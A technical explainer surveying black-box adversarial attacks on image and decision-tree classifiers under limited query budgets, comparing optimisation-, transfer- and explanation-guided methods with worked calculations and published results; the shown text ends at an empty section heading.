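# Black-box adversarial examples under tight query budgets: optimisation-based, transfer-based and explanation-guided attacks compared

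## What can an attacker do with a classifier it can only query?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong after getting the original right. The best-known examples are photographs. Changing the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice can make a neural network that labelled a picture "cat" label it "dog". Most early work assumed that the attacker has the whole model, but outsiders rarely do. A commercial classifier usually runs on its owner's servers, and outsiders can only send an input and read the answer. Researchers call this the black-box setting and have studied it heavily, above all for images. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Suya, Suri and colleagues found 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers from 2014 to 2023.

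Each query costs money, takes time or risks revealing the attack. How often an attack succeeds within a few hundred or a few thousand queries therefore matters more than whether it can succeed eventually. The three broad approaches are to optimise the input using the classifier's answers, to craft it on another model and hope that it transfers, and to use an explanation of the classifier's decision to choose what to change.

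### The formal problem

Let x be the input, y its correct label and f the classifier, with f(x) = y before the attack. For a greyscale image, x is a list of brightness values, one per pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a list of changes of the same length, such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

This attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class will do. A targeted attack picks a class t in advance and needs f(x + δ) = t, which is harder because ending in any other wrong class counts as a failure. Without the perturbation bound ε, the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog. The definition assumes that a small enough change leaves the true label the same, and as Suya and colleagues note, published evaluations mostly take this for granted.

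The subscript p stands for the norm, the rule for measuring the size of δ. Three norms dominate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 "norm" (not strictly a norm, but everyone uses the word) counts how many values changed at all. An image of four pixels with brightness 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80 is enough to show how far they can disagree:

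| Perturbation | Resulting image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03, −0.03, +0.03, +0.03 | 0.23, 0.47, 0.53, 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 4 |
| 0, 0, +0.40, 0 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 allows a faint change to every pixel but not a single bright dot, while an ℓ0 limit of one pixel allows the dot but not the faint change.

The gap widens with image size. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) sets an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, about 13 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and moving each of them by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 distance of 19.4. Turning one pixel from black to white gives only 1.7. We can therefore infer little about an attack's success rate under one norm from its success rate under another, even on the same classifier.

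Some attacks start with a large perturbation that already fools the classifier and then shrink it. Comparing them with other attacks still requires fixing ε and counting a success only from the query at which the perturbation first fits within that bound.

### The margin loss

Whether f(x + δ) equals y is a yes-or-no matter, and a search needs something finer to steer by. Attackers therefore track a number that falls as the classifier comes closer to an error. A common choice, which Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, also adopt, is the margin loss. With s(x, c) for the score that the classifier gives to class c,

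L(x, y) = s(x, y) − max s(x, c) over all classes c other than y.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive while the correct class leads, and the attack has succeeded once it drops below zero. Suppose a service scores a photograph of a cat 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for fox, which gives a margin of 0.50. A first perturbation changes the scores to 0.55, 0.38 and 0.07, reducing the margin to 0.17. A second changes them to 0.44, 0.49 and 0.07, so the margin is −0.05 and the service labels the photograph "dog".

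The basic attack loop in Fu and colleagues generates a candidate within the perturbation bound, queries the target model, and keeps the candidate if it lowers the margin. The loop stops when the margin is negative or the query budget runs out. Producing one candidate can itself take several queries, so the number of iterations may be far smaller than the query budget.

In a targeted attack, the chosen class replaces the strongest rival in the margin. A negative margin then doesn't guarantee success, because the chosen class has to beat every other class, not only the original one. For example, if an attacker wants a cat image labelled "dog" and the scores are 0.30 for cat, 0.33 for dog and 0.37 for fox, the cat-minus-dog margin is −0.03, but the classifier still returns "fox".

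### What the service gives away

An attacker with white-box access holds the model's parameters. It can compute the gradient of the loss, meaning the rate at which the loss changes with each input value, for all pixels in one backward pass through the network. This is why white-box attacks are cheap. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and so has to do without that gradient, although it may still know something about the model, such as its architecture or the public dataset behind it. How badly it misses the gradient depends on what comes back from each query. From the most informative answer to the least:

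- **All scores.** The service returns a score for every class, and the attacker can compute any margin it likes. Suya and colleagues expect this where the classes are few, or where the model runs on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave.
- **The top few scores.** When Ilyas and colleagues attacked the Google Cloud Vision service, it returned at most ten classes per image, with confidence figures that did not add up to one. An untargeted attacker loses little here, since the margin needs only the top two scores. A targeted attacker whose chosen class is not on the list learns nothing about it.
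- **The label only.** A photo application attaches tags without scores, or a face-recognition tool reports a match or a mismatch. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) treats this as the worst case for the attacker, and the photograph above shows why: the first perturbation removed two thirds of the margin, yet the label stayed "cat", so a label-only attacker would have seen no progress at all.

"Label-only" usually means that the service returns a single predicted class, a setting many authors call "decision-based" or "hard-label". Ilyas and colleagues also use the term for a service that returns several labels in ranked order without scores.

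Any of these answers can come with an explanation. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, for example, presents explanations as a built-in part of the Vertex AI platform. According to Packt's *Explainable AI features available in Google Cloud Vertex AI*, a customer who requests an explanation receives the prediction and a number showing how much each input feature contributed to it.

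Suya and colleagues think a deployed service is most likely to return just the top few scores, but they found only one attack designed for that case among those they surveyed. Most of the experimental evidence is for attacks that receive either the scores for all classes or only the predicted label, so a reader judging a real service often has to interpolate between the two.

Finally, some attackers cannot query the classifier before they attack. A malware author, for example, may have no way to test a file on the victim's scanner. The attacker must then prepare the input elsewhere and send it once.

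### Why the budget is tight

The query budget is the largest number of inputs that the attacker may send to the target model for one adversarial example. Price is the most obvious limit. In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues cited a commercial image filter that charged $2.40 per thousand queries, so an attack of a million queries would cost $2,400. Prices have since fallen. In mid-2026 AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* listed label detection by its image-analysis service at $1 per thousand images for the first million images a month, excluding any free allowance. Rate limits add waiting time. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* lists default limits for most image operations of between 5 and 100 requests a second per account, depending on the region and the operation.

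| Queries | Price | Time at 5 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.10 | 20 seconds |
| 1,000 | $1.00 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 10,000 | $10.00 | 33 minutes |

Google's terms are similar. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* listed $1.50 per thousand label detections in September 2025, with the first thousand free each month. The default limit is 1,800 label detection requests a minute for each customer project.

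Ten dollars and half an hour for one image will not stop anyone who has a reason to attack. But a thousand adversarial examples at 10,000 queries each take ten million queries, which would cost $7,200 on AWS even with volume discounts, if they were all made in one month. Explanations can add to this. Google Cloud charges the same rate for computing time on explanations as on predictions, but explanations take longer to process, according to its *Agent Platform pricing*, so a query that also returns an explanation still counts as one query but may cost more.

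The third limit is the risk of detection. An attacker that refines one photograph step by step sends the service hundreds of near-copies of it, which ordinary customers seldom do. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses this pattern to detect attacks. For a single image, then, a budget of 1,000 queries limits the attacker's exposure far more than its spending. An attacker who has the encrypted model on its own machine, however, can query it as often as it likes.

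### Success rate at a budget

The success rate at a budget is the share of attacked inputs for which the attacker finds a valid adversarial example within both the query budget and the perturbation bound. Many papers instead report the mean number of queries over successful runs, which can be very misleading. Suppose an attack is run on ten different images, with a cap of 10,000 queries per image. Eight runs succeed, after 40, 60, 80, 120, 300, 700, 900 and 4,000 queries, and the other two fail.

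| Budget | Successful runs | Success rate | Mean queries over successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 60 |
| 1,000 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 314 |
| 10,000 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 775 |

As the query budget grows, the attack fools the classifier on more images, but its mean query count also rises because the additional successes come from slower runs. Stopping every run after 100 queries could lower the same attack's reported mean from 775 to 60, making it appear thirteen times as efficient.

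The mean is also a poor guide to planning. A budget equal to the mean, 775 queries, would have sufficed for six of the ten images. Without the one run that took 4,000 queries, the mean falls by more than half. The median is less sensitive to a single slow run, but it also depends on whether failures are counted. It is 210 queries over the eight successes and 500 over all ten runs if failures are ranked as slower than any success.

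Ilyas and colleagues handled this fairly well. They capped each run at a high limit (a million queries when the attacker sees all scores) and reported the success rate and median query count, along with the distribution of query counts for two of their three settings. A reader can work out the success rate at any smaller budget from such a distribution, but not from a mean alone.

The choice of images also affects the measured success rate. The classifier in their experiments ranks the right class first for 78% of images, so counting its existing errors as successes would give an untargeted attack a success rate of about 22% before its first query. A sound evaluation includes only images that the classifier gets right and counts every query to the target model, including any that the attacker uses for preparation.

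### Three ways to spend the queries

Optimisation-based attacks require no knowledge of the model or its training data, but the attacker must query the classifier for each piece of information. If the classifier returns scores, the attacker tries a change, observes its effect on the margin and uses the result to choose the next change. Some methods estimate the gradient from many small trial changes and then step along it, while others keep whichever random change lowers the margin. If the classifier returns only labels, the attacker typically starts from an image that the classifier already assigns to a wrong class and moves it towards the original, checking on the way that the label stays wrong.

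In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts an adversarial example on a surrogate model and then sends it to the target. The attacker can download the surrogate ready-made, train it on their own data, or train it on answers collected from the target, in which case those queries count towards the budget. Because the attacker has the surrogate's parameters, they can compute its exact gradients without querying the target. Success depends on the similarity between the two models' decision boundaries (the surfaces in input space where the predicted class changes) and on whether the perturbation exploits something both models share. Hybrid attacks use the surrogate to find a starting point or promising directions, then correct them using the target's answers.

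Explanation-guided attacks concentrate the perturbation on the input features that most influence the prediction. If a classifier recognises a cat mainly by its ears, changing the wallpaper behind the cat wastes queries. To find the influential features, the attacker uses an attribution, an explanation that gives each feature a number for its influence on the prediction. The service may supply the explanation with the prediction (a returned explanation), or the attacker may work it out by querying the target or using a surrogate (a computed explanation).

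### How an attribution comes about

Three techniques for producing attributions recur throughout this literature, and they differ in what they need from the model.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only the classifier's outputs. It divides an image into patches, makes many variants with some patches blanked out, and has the classifier score each variant. It then fits a weighted sum of the patches to those scores, counting variants closer to the original more heavily. A patch's weight in that sum is its attribution. Scoring each variant takes one query, so an attacker who runs LIME against the target has fewer queries left for the attack itself.

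SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, uses a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Google Cloud describes each feature as a player in a game who receives a share of the credit for the result. Suppose the classifier scores "cat" at 0.10 when both ears and whiskers are blanked out, 0.50 with only the ears visible, 0.30 with only the whiskers and 0.90 with both. If the ears are added first, they raise the score by 0.40 and the whiskers then add another 0.40. If the whiskers are added first, they contribute 0.20 and the ears 0.60. Averaging over the two orders gives the ears 0.50 and the whiskers 0.30, which add up to the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90. With 20 patches there are more than a million combinations to score, so practical versions use a sample. The result also depends on the baseline, here the blanked-out image, and Google Cloud warns that attributions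 may change significantly when the baseline does.

Gradient saliency uses the model's parameters to compute how fast the predicted class's score changes with each pixel. Pixels where the score changes quickly appear bright on the resulting map. An attacker without the parameters can compute such a map on a surrogate model, or may be able to get one from a service that provides it.

Score-based attacks use their queries to estimate the gradient, whose sign indicates which way to move each pixel. Many saliency maps drop that sign and show only the gradient's size. LIME and SHAP measure the effect of removing a whole patch, which is usually a far larger change than an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 permits. An attacker can use their values to decide where to look, but not to determine which way to push the pixels there or whether any push within the limit will be enough.

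## Why do score-based optimisation attacks need so many queries?

The most direct way to estimate a gradient from scores is to change one pixel value at a time. The attacker raises the value by a tiny amount h and queries the classifier, lowers it by h and queries again, and divides the difference between the two margins by 2h:

gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ stands for a change of 1 to the i-th value and 0 to all the others. This is a two-sided finite difference. It works on any classifier whose scores change smoothly, but every value takes two queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries, or about $300 at AWS's 2026 price for label detection. An attack usually takes many steps and needs a fresh gradient for each.

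Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on finite differences and had to find ways around this cost. Their largest target, the image classifier Inception-v3, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, for which one full gradient needs 536,406 queries. ZOO (short for zeroth-order optimisation, meaning optimisation from function values alone) therefore estimates only 128 values of the gradient at a time and moves the image after each batch of 256 queries. On large images it starts with a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, enlarges it to full size, and switches to a finer grid when progress stalls. On the finer grids it concentrates on regions where earlier steps made the largest changes. It also works with the logarithms of the scores, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. Even with these savings, an ImageNet attack could still take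 millions of queries. (ImageNet is a collection of photographs and the standard test for large image classifiers.)

### Random directions

An attacker can also change every pixel at once. Ilyas and colleagues did this in 2018 with a method called natural evolution strategies, or NES. The attacker draws a random direction u, a list of n independent numbers from a bell curve with variance 1, where n is the number of input values. Querying x + σu and x − σu, for some small σ, gives the slope of the margin along u. After doing this for B directions, the attacker adds them up, each weighted by its slope:

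ĝ = (1/B) Σ [(L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)) / 2σ] · u.

To lower the margin, the attacker moves each pixel a small fixed step against the sign of the estimated gradient ĝ, clips the result to the perturbation bound and repeats.

For small σ, the average of ĝ over many draws is the true gradient g, but a single estimate can be far from that average. If the margin is close to linear near x, one direction contributes (g·u)u. Turn the axes so that the first one points along g. The expected squared length of (g·u)u is then ‖g‖² times the average of u₁²(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²). The first product averages 3 and each of the other n − 1 averages 1, which makes n + 2. Subtracting the squared length of the mean leaves n + 1, and averaging over B independent directions divides this by B:

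E‖ĝ − g‖² = ((n + 1)/B) · ‖g‖².

With 150,528 inputs and 50 directions, the factor is about 3,011. The error is typically 55 times as long as the gradient itself.

Length matters little, since the attacker chooses the step size anyway. What matters is the angle between estimate and gradient, usually measured by its cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the 50 random directions are orthogonal to one another, the queries reveal exactly the part of the gradient that lies in the 50-dimensional space they span. On average that part holds B/n of the gradient's squared length, so the root-mean-square cosine is

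√(B/n) = √(50/150,528) ≈ 0.018.

After 100 queries, then, the attacker has a direction almost at right angles to the one it wants.

The number of queries needed depends on the perturbation bound. Suppose the margin is exactly linear and the nearest point where the classifier errs lies at an ℓ2 distance d. A perturbation of length ε reaches the error only if its cosine with the best direction is at least d/ε. Finding such a perturbation takes about n(d/ε)² random directions, where n is the number of inputs. For n = 150,000, d = 1 and ε = 5, the attacker needs a cosine of 0.2, and hence some 6,000 directions and 12,000 queries, two per direction. Halving ε would quadruple the number of queries. It makes little difference whether the attacker uses these directions for one large step or divides them among many small ones, because the errors of the small steps partly cancel. Real margins curve,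 so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why attacks need more queries when there are more inputs or the bound is tighter.

Under an ℓ∞ bound, the attacker needs only the signs of the gradient's components, and does not need reliable estimates of most of them. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave a random 20% of the components their true sign and the rest a random sign, so about 60% of the signs were correct. After a single step of 0.05 using these signs, the classifier misclassified more than 60% of 1,000 random ImageNet images, although that figure may include images it already misclassified before the step.

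Getting 60% of the signs right still takes many queries. If the gradient's values roughly follow a bell curve, an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is c gets a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π of the signs right. For c = 0.018 that is 50.6%, barely better than chance. Reaching 60% requires a cosine of 0.31, which takes about 14,400 directions and 29,000 queries on a 224 by 224 image. Actual attacks often finish sooner because some images need far fewer correct signs and an attack that takes many steps can adjust along the way.

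NES was nonetheless a large advance. With an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, Ilyas and colleagues made Inception-v3 assign a chosen wrong class to 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images, using a median of 11,550 queries. They also tried a harder setting in which the service returns only the top class and its score. The attacker starts from a picture of the chosen class, so that its score is visible, and alternates between moving the picture towards the original image and raising that score. The success rate fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624 queries, about four times as many.

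### Searching a smaller space

Since the cost grows with the number of dimensions, an obvious remedy is to search in fewer. The attacker can draw random directions as tiny colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 values, and enlarge each one to 224 by 224. Fifty orthogonal directions in a 3,072-dimensional space that contains the gradient give a root-mean-square cosine of

√(50/3,072) ≈ 0.13,

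seven times the earlier figure. In the full space, the same accuracy would take 2,450 directions.

The small space usually contains only part of the gradient. If the gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with its best approximation in that space, the 0.13 falls to 0.064, which is still a worthwhile gain. But if the 3,072-dimensional space is chosen at random, the cosine is only about 1/7, and the whole advantage disappears. Reducing the dimension saves queries only if the attacker knows something about where the gradient lies. The attacker has such knowledge for photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values, which a coarse grid can approximate.

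Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, combined the smaller space with random directions. They enlarged the perturbation either by ordinary image resizing or with the decoder of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. Until the first success, their attack tries just one random direction per step, at a cost of two queries. They compared it with ZOO in targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images that Inception-v3 classified correctly:

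| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries to first success |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 76% | 2,226,405 |
| AutoZOOM with resizing | 100% | 14,229 |
| AutoZOOM with autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 |

AutoZOOM's first successful adversarial examples had about three times the distortion of ZOO's. When both attacks had to meet the same limit on ℓ2 distortion, the gap in query counts hardly changed. The autoencoder version of AutoZOOM needed 14,915 queries and ZOO needed 2,296,294. Using the autoencoder instead of plain resizing saved only 5% of queries.

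ZOO searched the same reduced space in this comparison, so the smaller space cannot explain the 150-fold difference. Dividing the means by the queries per step gives about 8,700 steps for ZOO and 7,100 for AutoZOOM with resizing. The step counts are similar, but ZOO used 128 times as many queries per step. In the linear calculation above, 128 single-value measurements are as informative as 128 random directions, so ZOO's extra queries apparently made its gradient estimates more accurate, but its steps were too small for that accuracy to speed up the attack. AutoZOOM still needed the smaller space, since it did not succeed within 200,000 queries on the full-size image.

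Tu and colleagues also prove a bound on the estimation error. If the attacker scales the estimate down suitably, the main term of the bound no longer depends on the number of inputs. This does not solve the problem of dimension, because scaling changes only the length of the estimate and not its cosine with the gradient. An estimate of zero, for example, would have an error of exactly ‖g‖², which is below the bound, but would be useless for an attack.

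### Reusing what the attacker already knows

*Prior Convictions* shows that a cleverer estimator could get little more out of the same queries unless the attacker already knows something about the gradient. Each finite difference along a direction gives one linear equation about the gradient, and with far fewer equations than unknowns, the natural solution is the shortest vector that satisfies them all. The paper proves that, without prior knowledge, this least-squares solution is optimal in a precise statistical sense, and that NES comes very close to it when there are few queries compared with input dimensions.

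The paper uses two kinds of prior knowledge about the gradient. First, the gradient changes slowly during an attack, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between the true gradients at successive NES steps. Second, it varies slowly across the image, so the attacker can treat square tiles of pixels as single values, much as AutoZOOM does with its coarse grid. The resulting method, Bandits, is named after a family of problems about learning from limited feedback. It keeps a running estimate of the gradient on the tiles. At each step it shifts the estimate in two opposite random directions, uses two queries to find which version lowers the margin more, corrects the estimate accordingly and moves the image along it.

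The experiment consisted of untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image:

| Attack | Success, ℓ∞ | Mean queries, ℓ∞ | Success, ℓ2 | Mean queries, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 77.8% | 1,735 | 65.6% | 2,938 |
| Bandits, earlier gradients only | 88.4% | 1,781 | 69.6% | 2,690 |
| Bandits, earlier gradients and tiles | 95.4% | 1,117 | 84.5% | 1,858 |

The means cover only successful runs, which makes the second row look worse than it is. Reusing gradients under the ℓ∞ bound nearly halved the failures but slightly raised the mean. On the images where NES also succeeded, reusing gradients cut the mean from 1,735 to 1,214 queries, and adding the tiles cut it to 703.

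In theory, memory could have saved more queries. If the similarity between gradients is multiplied by 0.9 with every step, the best weighted sum of old estimates is as accurate as one fresh estimate with 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … ≈ 5.3 times as many queries. The measured saving from memory alone was only 30%. One likely reason is that the image already contains the earlier steps, so NES already benefits from past estimates and the memory in Bandits adds less than calculated.

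All these figures date from 2018 and concern Inception-v3, an old classifier trained without any defence, so they are a poor guide to how many queries an attack on a current service would need. They are more useful for comparing the methods, but only within the same table, because targeted and untargeted attacks differ so much in difficulty.

### Attacks that skip the gradient

Several later attacks do without an estimate: they try a change outright and keep it if it helps.

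SimBA, from 2019, tests one direction at a time, picked at random from a set of mutually orthogonal directions such as single pixels or smooth wave patterns. If a small step in that direction lowers the score of the correct class, SimBA keeps the step. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it moves on to another direction. Because the directions are orthogonal, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is easy to control. For example, 400 accepted steps of 0.2 give a length of 0.2 × √400 = 4.

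SimBA uses only the sign of each slope and ignores its size, but on a linear margin this loses little information. The first attempt succeeds half the time, so a direction takes 1.5 queries on average instead of two. With random directions, 100 queries produce a perturbation whose cosine with the best direction is about 0.017, compared with 0.018 for the orthogonal NES estimate. SimBA also needs no separate decision about how far to trust the estimate, and it can save more queries by using only smooth patterns, which is another way of searching a smaller space. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *GSBA^K* that SimBA outperforms the methods that estimate gradients, despite its simplicity.

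SignHunter, from 2020, searches only for the sign of each pixel's change, because under an ℓ∞ bound the best perturbation of a linear margin moves every pixel up or down by the full ε. It guesses all the signs, then flips them across the whole image, then in each half, then in each quarter, and so on, keeping every flip that lowers the margin. For example, the margin's gradient at four pixels might be −0.6, −0.3, +0.2 and +0.5, with ε = 0.05.

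| Signs tried | Change in the margin | Keep? |
|---|---|---|
| + + + + | −0.01 | starting guess |
| − − − − | +0.01 | no |
| − − + + | +0.08 | no |
| + + − − | −0.08 | yes |

SignHunter found all four signs in four queries, whereas two-sided differences would have taken eight. The example is favourable because neighbouring pixels share the same sign. If the signs alternated, SignHunter would have to test single pixels, and finding every sign in a large image would again take a number of queries proportional to the image's size. The attack saves queries because it succeeds long before it has found every sign.

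Square Attack, also from 2020, gives up on measuring anything and searches at random. Its ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour in each stripe up or down by the full ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. The squares start large and shrink according to a fixed schedule.
3. For each colour in the square, choose +ε or −ε at random and set all the pixels there to their original value plus that amount, without leaving the permitted brightness range.
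4. Query the classifier. Keep the new square if the margin has fallen, and otherwise restore the old one.
5. Return to step 2 until the margin is negative or the budget runs out.

Each attempt takes one query. Most of the perturbation is always at the edge of the bound, so the attack uses nearly all the change it is allowed from the first query. The squares exploit the same regularity as the tiles in Bandits. If the gradient values in a 10 by 10 square all have the same sign and size, changing every pixel by the same amount has 100 times the effect of changing one. If the signs were random, the effects would mostly cancel, leaving a combined effect about ten times that of one pixel.

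### The picture in 2025 and 2026

Reza and colleagues still describe Square Attack as the state of the art for ordinary ℓ2 attacks that use scores and no surrogate model. They add that it succeeds too rarely and needs too many queries when the perturbation bound is small. The linear calculation also predicts difficulty at small bounds for any attack of this kind.

GSBA^K uses the geometric approach of label-only attacks. It estimates the gradient at the original image with smooth random noise and follows the estimate until the label changes. At this decision boundary, it estimates the gradient again from the surrounding scores and searches along a semicircle for another boundary point closer to the original. It thus uses the scores to shorten a perturbation that already works, whereas NES and Square Attack search for an error within a fixed bound. GSBA^K can also attack services that return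 several labels, by trying to replace all of the top K labels at once.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that adversarial perturbations are "low-rank". A classifier with C classes has one score gradient per class, and the gradient of any loss computed from the scores is a weighted sum of these, so it lies in a space of at most C dimensions. With 1,000 classes and 50 directions, searching in this smaller space would raise the cosine to √(50/1,000) ≈ 0.22.

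The argument is correct but less useful to a black-box attacker than it seems, because the space depends on the target's parameters and changes with the image. Finding it exactly requires gradients that the attacker lacks. The gradient of the margin is a single direction, so an attacker who knew the one-dimensional space it spans would not need to search.

Liu and colleagues also present experimental evidence, but it concerns a different kind of low rank. They treat each colour channel as a matrix and find that attacks leave about 70% of its singular values (the strengths of the simple patterns that make up the matrix) nearly unchanged for ImageNet, and about 80% for CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. Rebuilding perturbations from only the top 20% of singular values raised their median ℓ2 length slightly, from 2.27 to 2.44. So the perturbations are regular, as the success of tiles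 and coarse grids had already suggested, but a 224 by 224 matrix with a fifth of its full rank still takes about 18,000 independent numbers to describe, 36% of the original 50,176.

The practical part of the paper is more convincing. The attacker computes gradients on a freely available reference model, weights them with an explanation of that model's decisions, trains an autoencoder on the result and draws its random directions from the autoencoder's compressed space. Liu and colleagues added this to Bandits and measured the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that fooled the classifier on each of 100 images per dataset:

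| Dataset | Median ℓ2, Bandits | Median ℓ2, low-rank Bandits | Success at ℓ2 ≤ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 11.18 | 2.73 | 6% → 32% |
| ImageNet | 10.55 | 4.00 | 2% → 16% |

These large gains are measured in distance, and the runs continued until they were close to convergence, so the table does not give the success rate at, for instance, 1,000 queries. The paper's most striking saving, 90% fewer queries for the same result, is for a label-only attack. The gains also depend on how the attacker builds the reduced space. When the team replaced the autoencoder with a linear method that kept the 9,024 strongest components of the same gradients, the attack did about as well as it had with no reduced space.

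### Why decision trees defeat gradient estimates

All the gradient-based methods assume that a small change to the input produces a small but measurable change in the scores, which is false for decision trees. A tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether a web address is longer than 60 characters, and ends at a leaf with a fixed value. A small change to the input has no effect unless it crosses a threshold. A model that adds up hundreds of trees has many more thresholds, but its scores are still piecewise constant, meaning that they stay flat between thresholds and can change only by jumping at one.

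Suppose a feature has the value 0.40, and the margin is 0.50 up to a threshold at 0.55 and −0.10 beyond it. An attacker with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 could succeed by raising the feature to 0.60. But finite differences with h = 0.0001, the setting in the original ZOO experiments, compare the margins at 0.3999 and 0.4001. Both are 0.50, so the estimated gradient is zero. Square Attack tries changes as large as the bound allows, so it can cross the threshold in one step.

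Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) measured how far this can mislead an evaluation in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained XGBoost, a widely used tool that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to recognise phishing addresses and malicious network traffic. Their robustness index is the classifier's accuracy under attack, averaged over ℓ∞ bounds from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations of each feature. A higher index means a more robust model or a weaker attack.

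| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Index under ZOO | Index under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 |

Anyone who tested the phishing model only with ZOO would conclude that attacks hardly affect it. ZOO had the larger budget: with 48 features, it had 980 queries per example at each bound, against 150 for Square Attack. Over five repetitions with different random seeds, the gap between the two attacks averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 on each of the four datasets, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

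More queries did not help ZOO on the phishing data. Rajhans and Khawarey varied the share of features it measured at a time from 12% to 100%, and in a separate test raised the number of steps from 20 to 200. The index for XGBoost did not change in either test. On UNSW-NB15, measuring more features helped somewhat, lowering the index from 0.964 to 0.852.

The paper goes a little too far in concluding that the failure is intrinsic to piecewise-constant scores. A random forest, which averages its trees, is also piecewise constant, yet ZOO did better against it, with an index of 0.915 on the phishing data and 0.654 on HIKARI-2021. The paper attributes this to smoother boundaries from averaging. The forest for the phishing data also had deeper trees, up to 12 levels against 6, and so probably many more thresholds for a small probe to cross. ZOO's success should therefore depend on the width of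 the probe relative to the distance between thresholds, but neither test varied that width. Wider probes might help, though the attack would then be close to simply trying large changes. The same problem can arise with a neural network if the service rounds its scores so coarsely that both queries return the same number.

The low indices under Square Attack also call for some caution, because the attack can change each feature independently, while real features constrain one another. For example, the number of packets in a connection limits the number of bytes. Many of the phishing features can take only two or three values, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations may produce an address that cannot exist. The experiment shows that the models misclassify inputs close to real ones, but an attacker would still have to build a working web page or connection with the required features.

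An attack can expose the weakness without using scores. HopSkipJump, which uses only predicted labels, lowered the XGBoost index on the phishing data to 0.653, well below the 0.980 under ZOO, although Rajhans and Khawarey ran it on only 120 test examples instead of 300.

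## What does it cost when the classifier returns only a label?

HopSkipJump had no margin to guide its search in that experiment. For an untargeted attacker, each query to a label-only service reveals only whether the classifier still labels the image correctly. That answer carries at most one bit of information, and it carries the full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If the attacker is already 98% sure that the label will stay "cat", the expected gain is 0.14 bits. Almost every small change to the original photograph leaves its label unchanged, so queries close to the photograph give almost no information. Label-only attacks therefore make most of their queries near the decision boundary, where the label is harder to predict.

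### Turning labels into distances

The boundary also gives the attacker a number to lower in place of the margin. Pick a direction v, move away from the original image x along it, and note how far the image has to go before the label changes:

g(v) = min { r > 0 : f(x + r·v) ≠ y }.

g(v) is an ℓ2 distance if v has an ℓ2 length of 1, and an ℓ∞ distance if every entry of v is +1 or −1. The attack succeeds once it finds a direction v with g(v) ≤ ε.

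Binary search measures g(v). Suppose the label is wrong at r = 1 and the true distance is 0.30. The attacker tries 0.5 (wrong label), 0.25 (right), 0.375 (wrong) and 0.3125 (wrong), and now knows that the boundary lies between 0.25 and 0.3125. Every query halves the interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to one part in 1,024. No cleverer scheme can guarantee this in nine, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 cases. (Binary search assumes that the label changes once along the way. If it changes back and forth, the search finds one of the crossings, which may not be the nearest.)

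A service that returns scores reveals the margin in one query, while a label-only attacker needs about ten queries to measure g(v), the distance from the image x to the decision boundary in direction v. Estimating the gradient of g by two-sided finite differences on a 224 by 224 colour image takes 301,056 values of g, or about three million queries. Once g(v) is known, comparing another direction v′ with v takes only one query, at x + g(v)·v′. If the classifier mislabels that point, g(v′) is no larger than g(v). Much of the progress in label-only attacks has come from using such comparisons instead of measuring g for each direction.

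### Following the boundary

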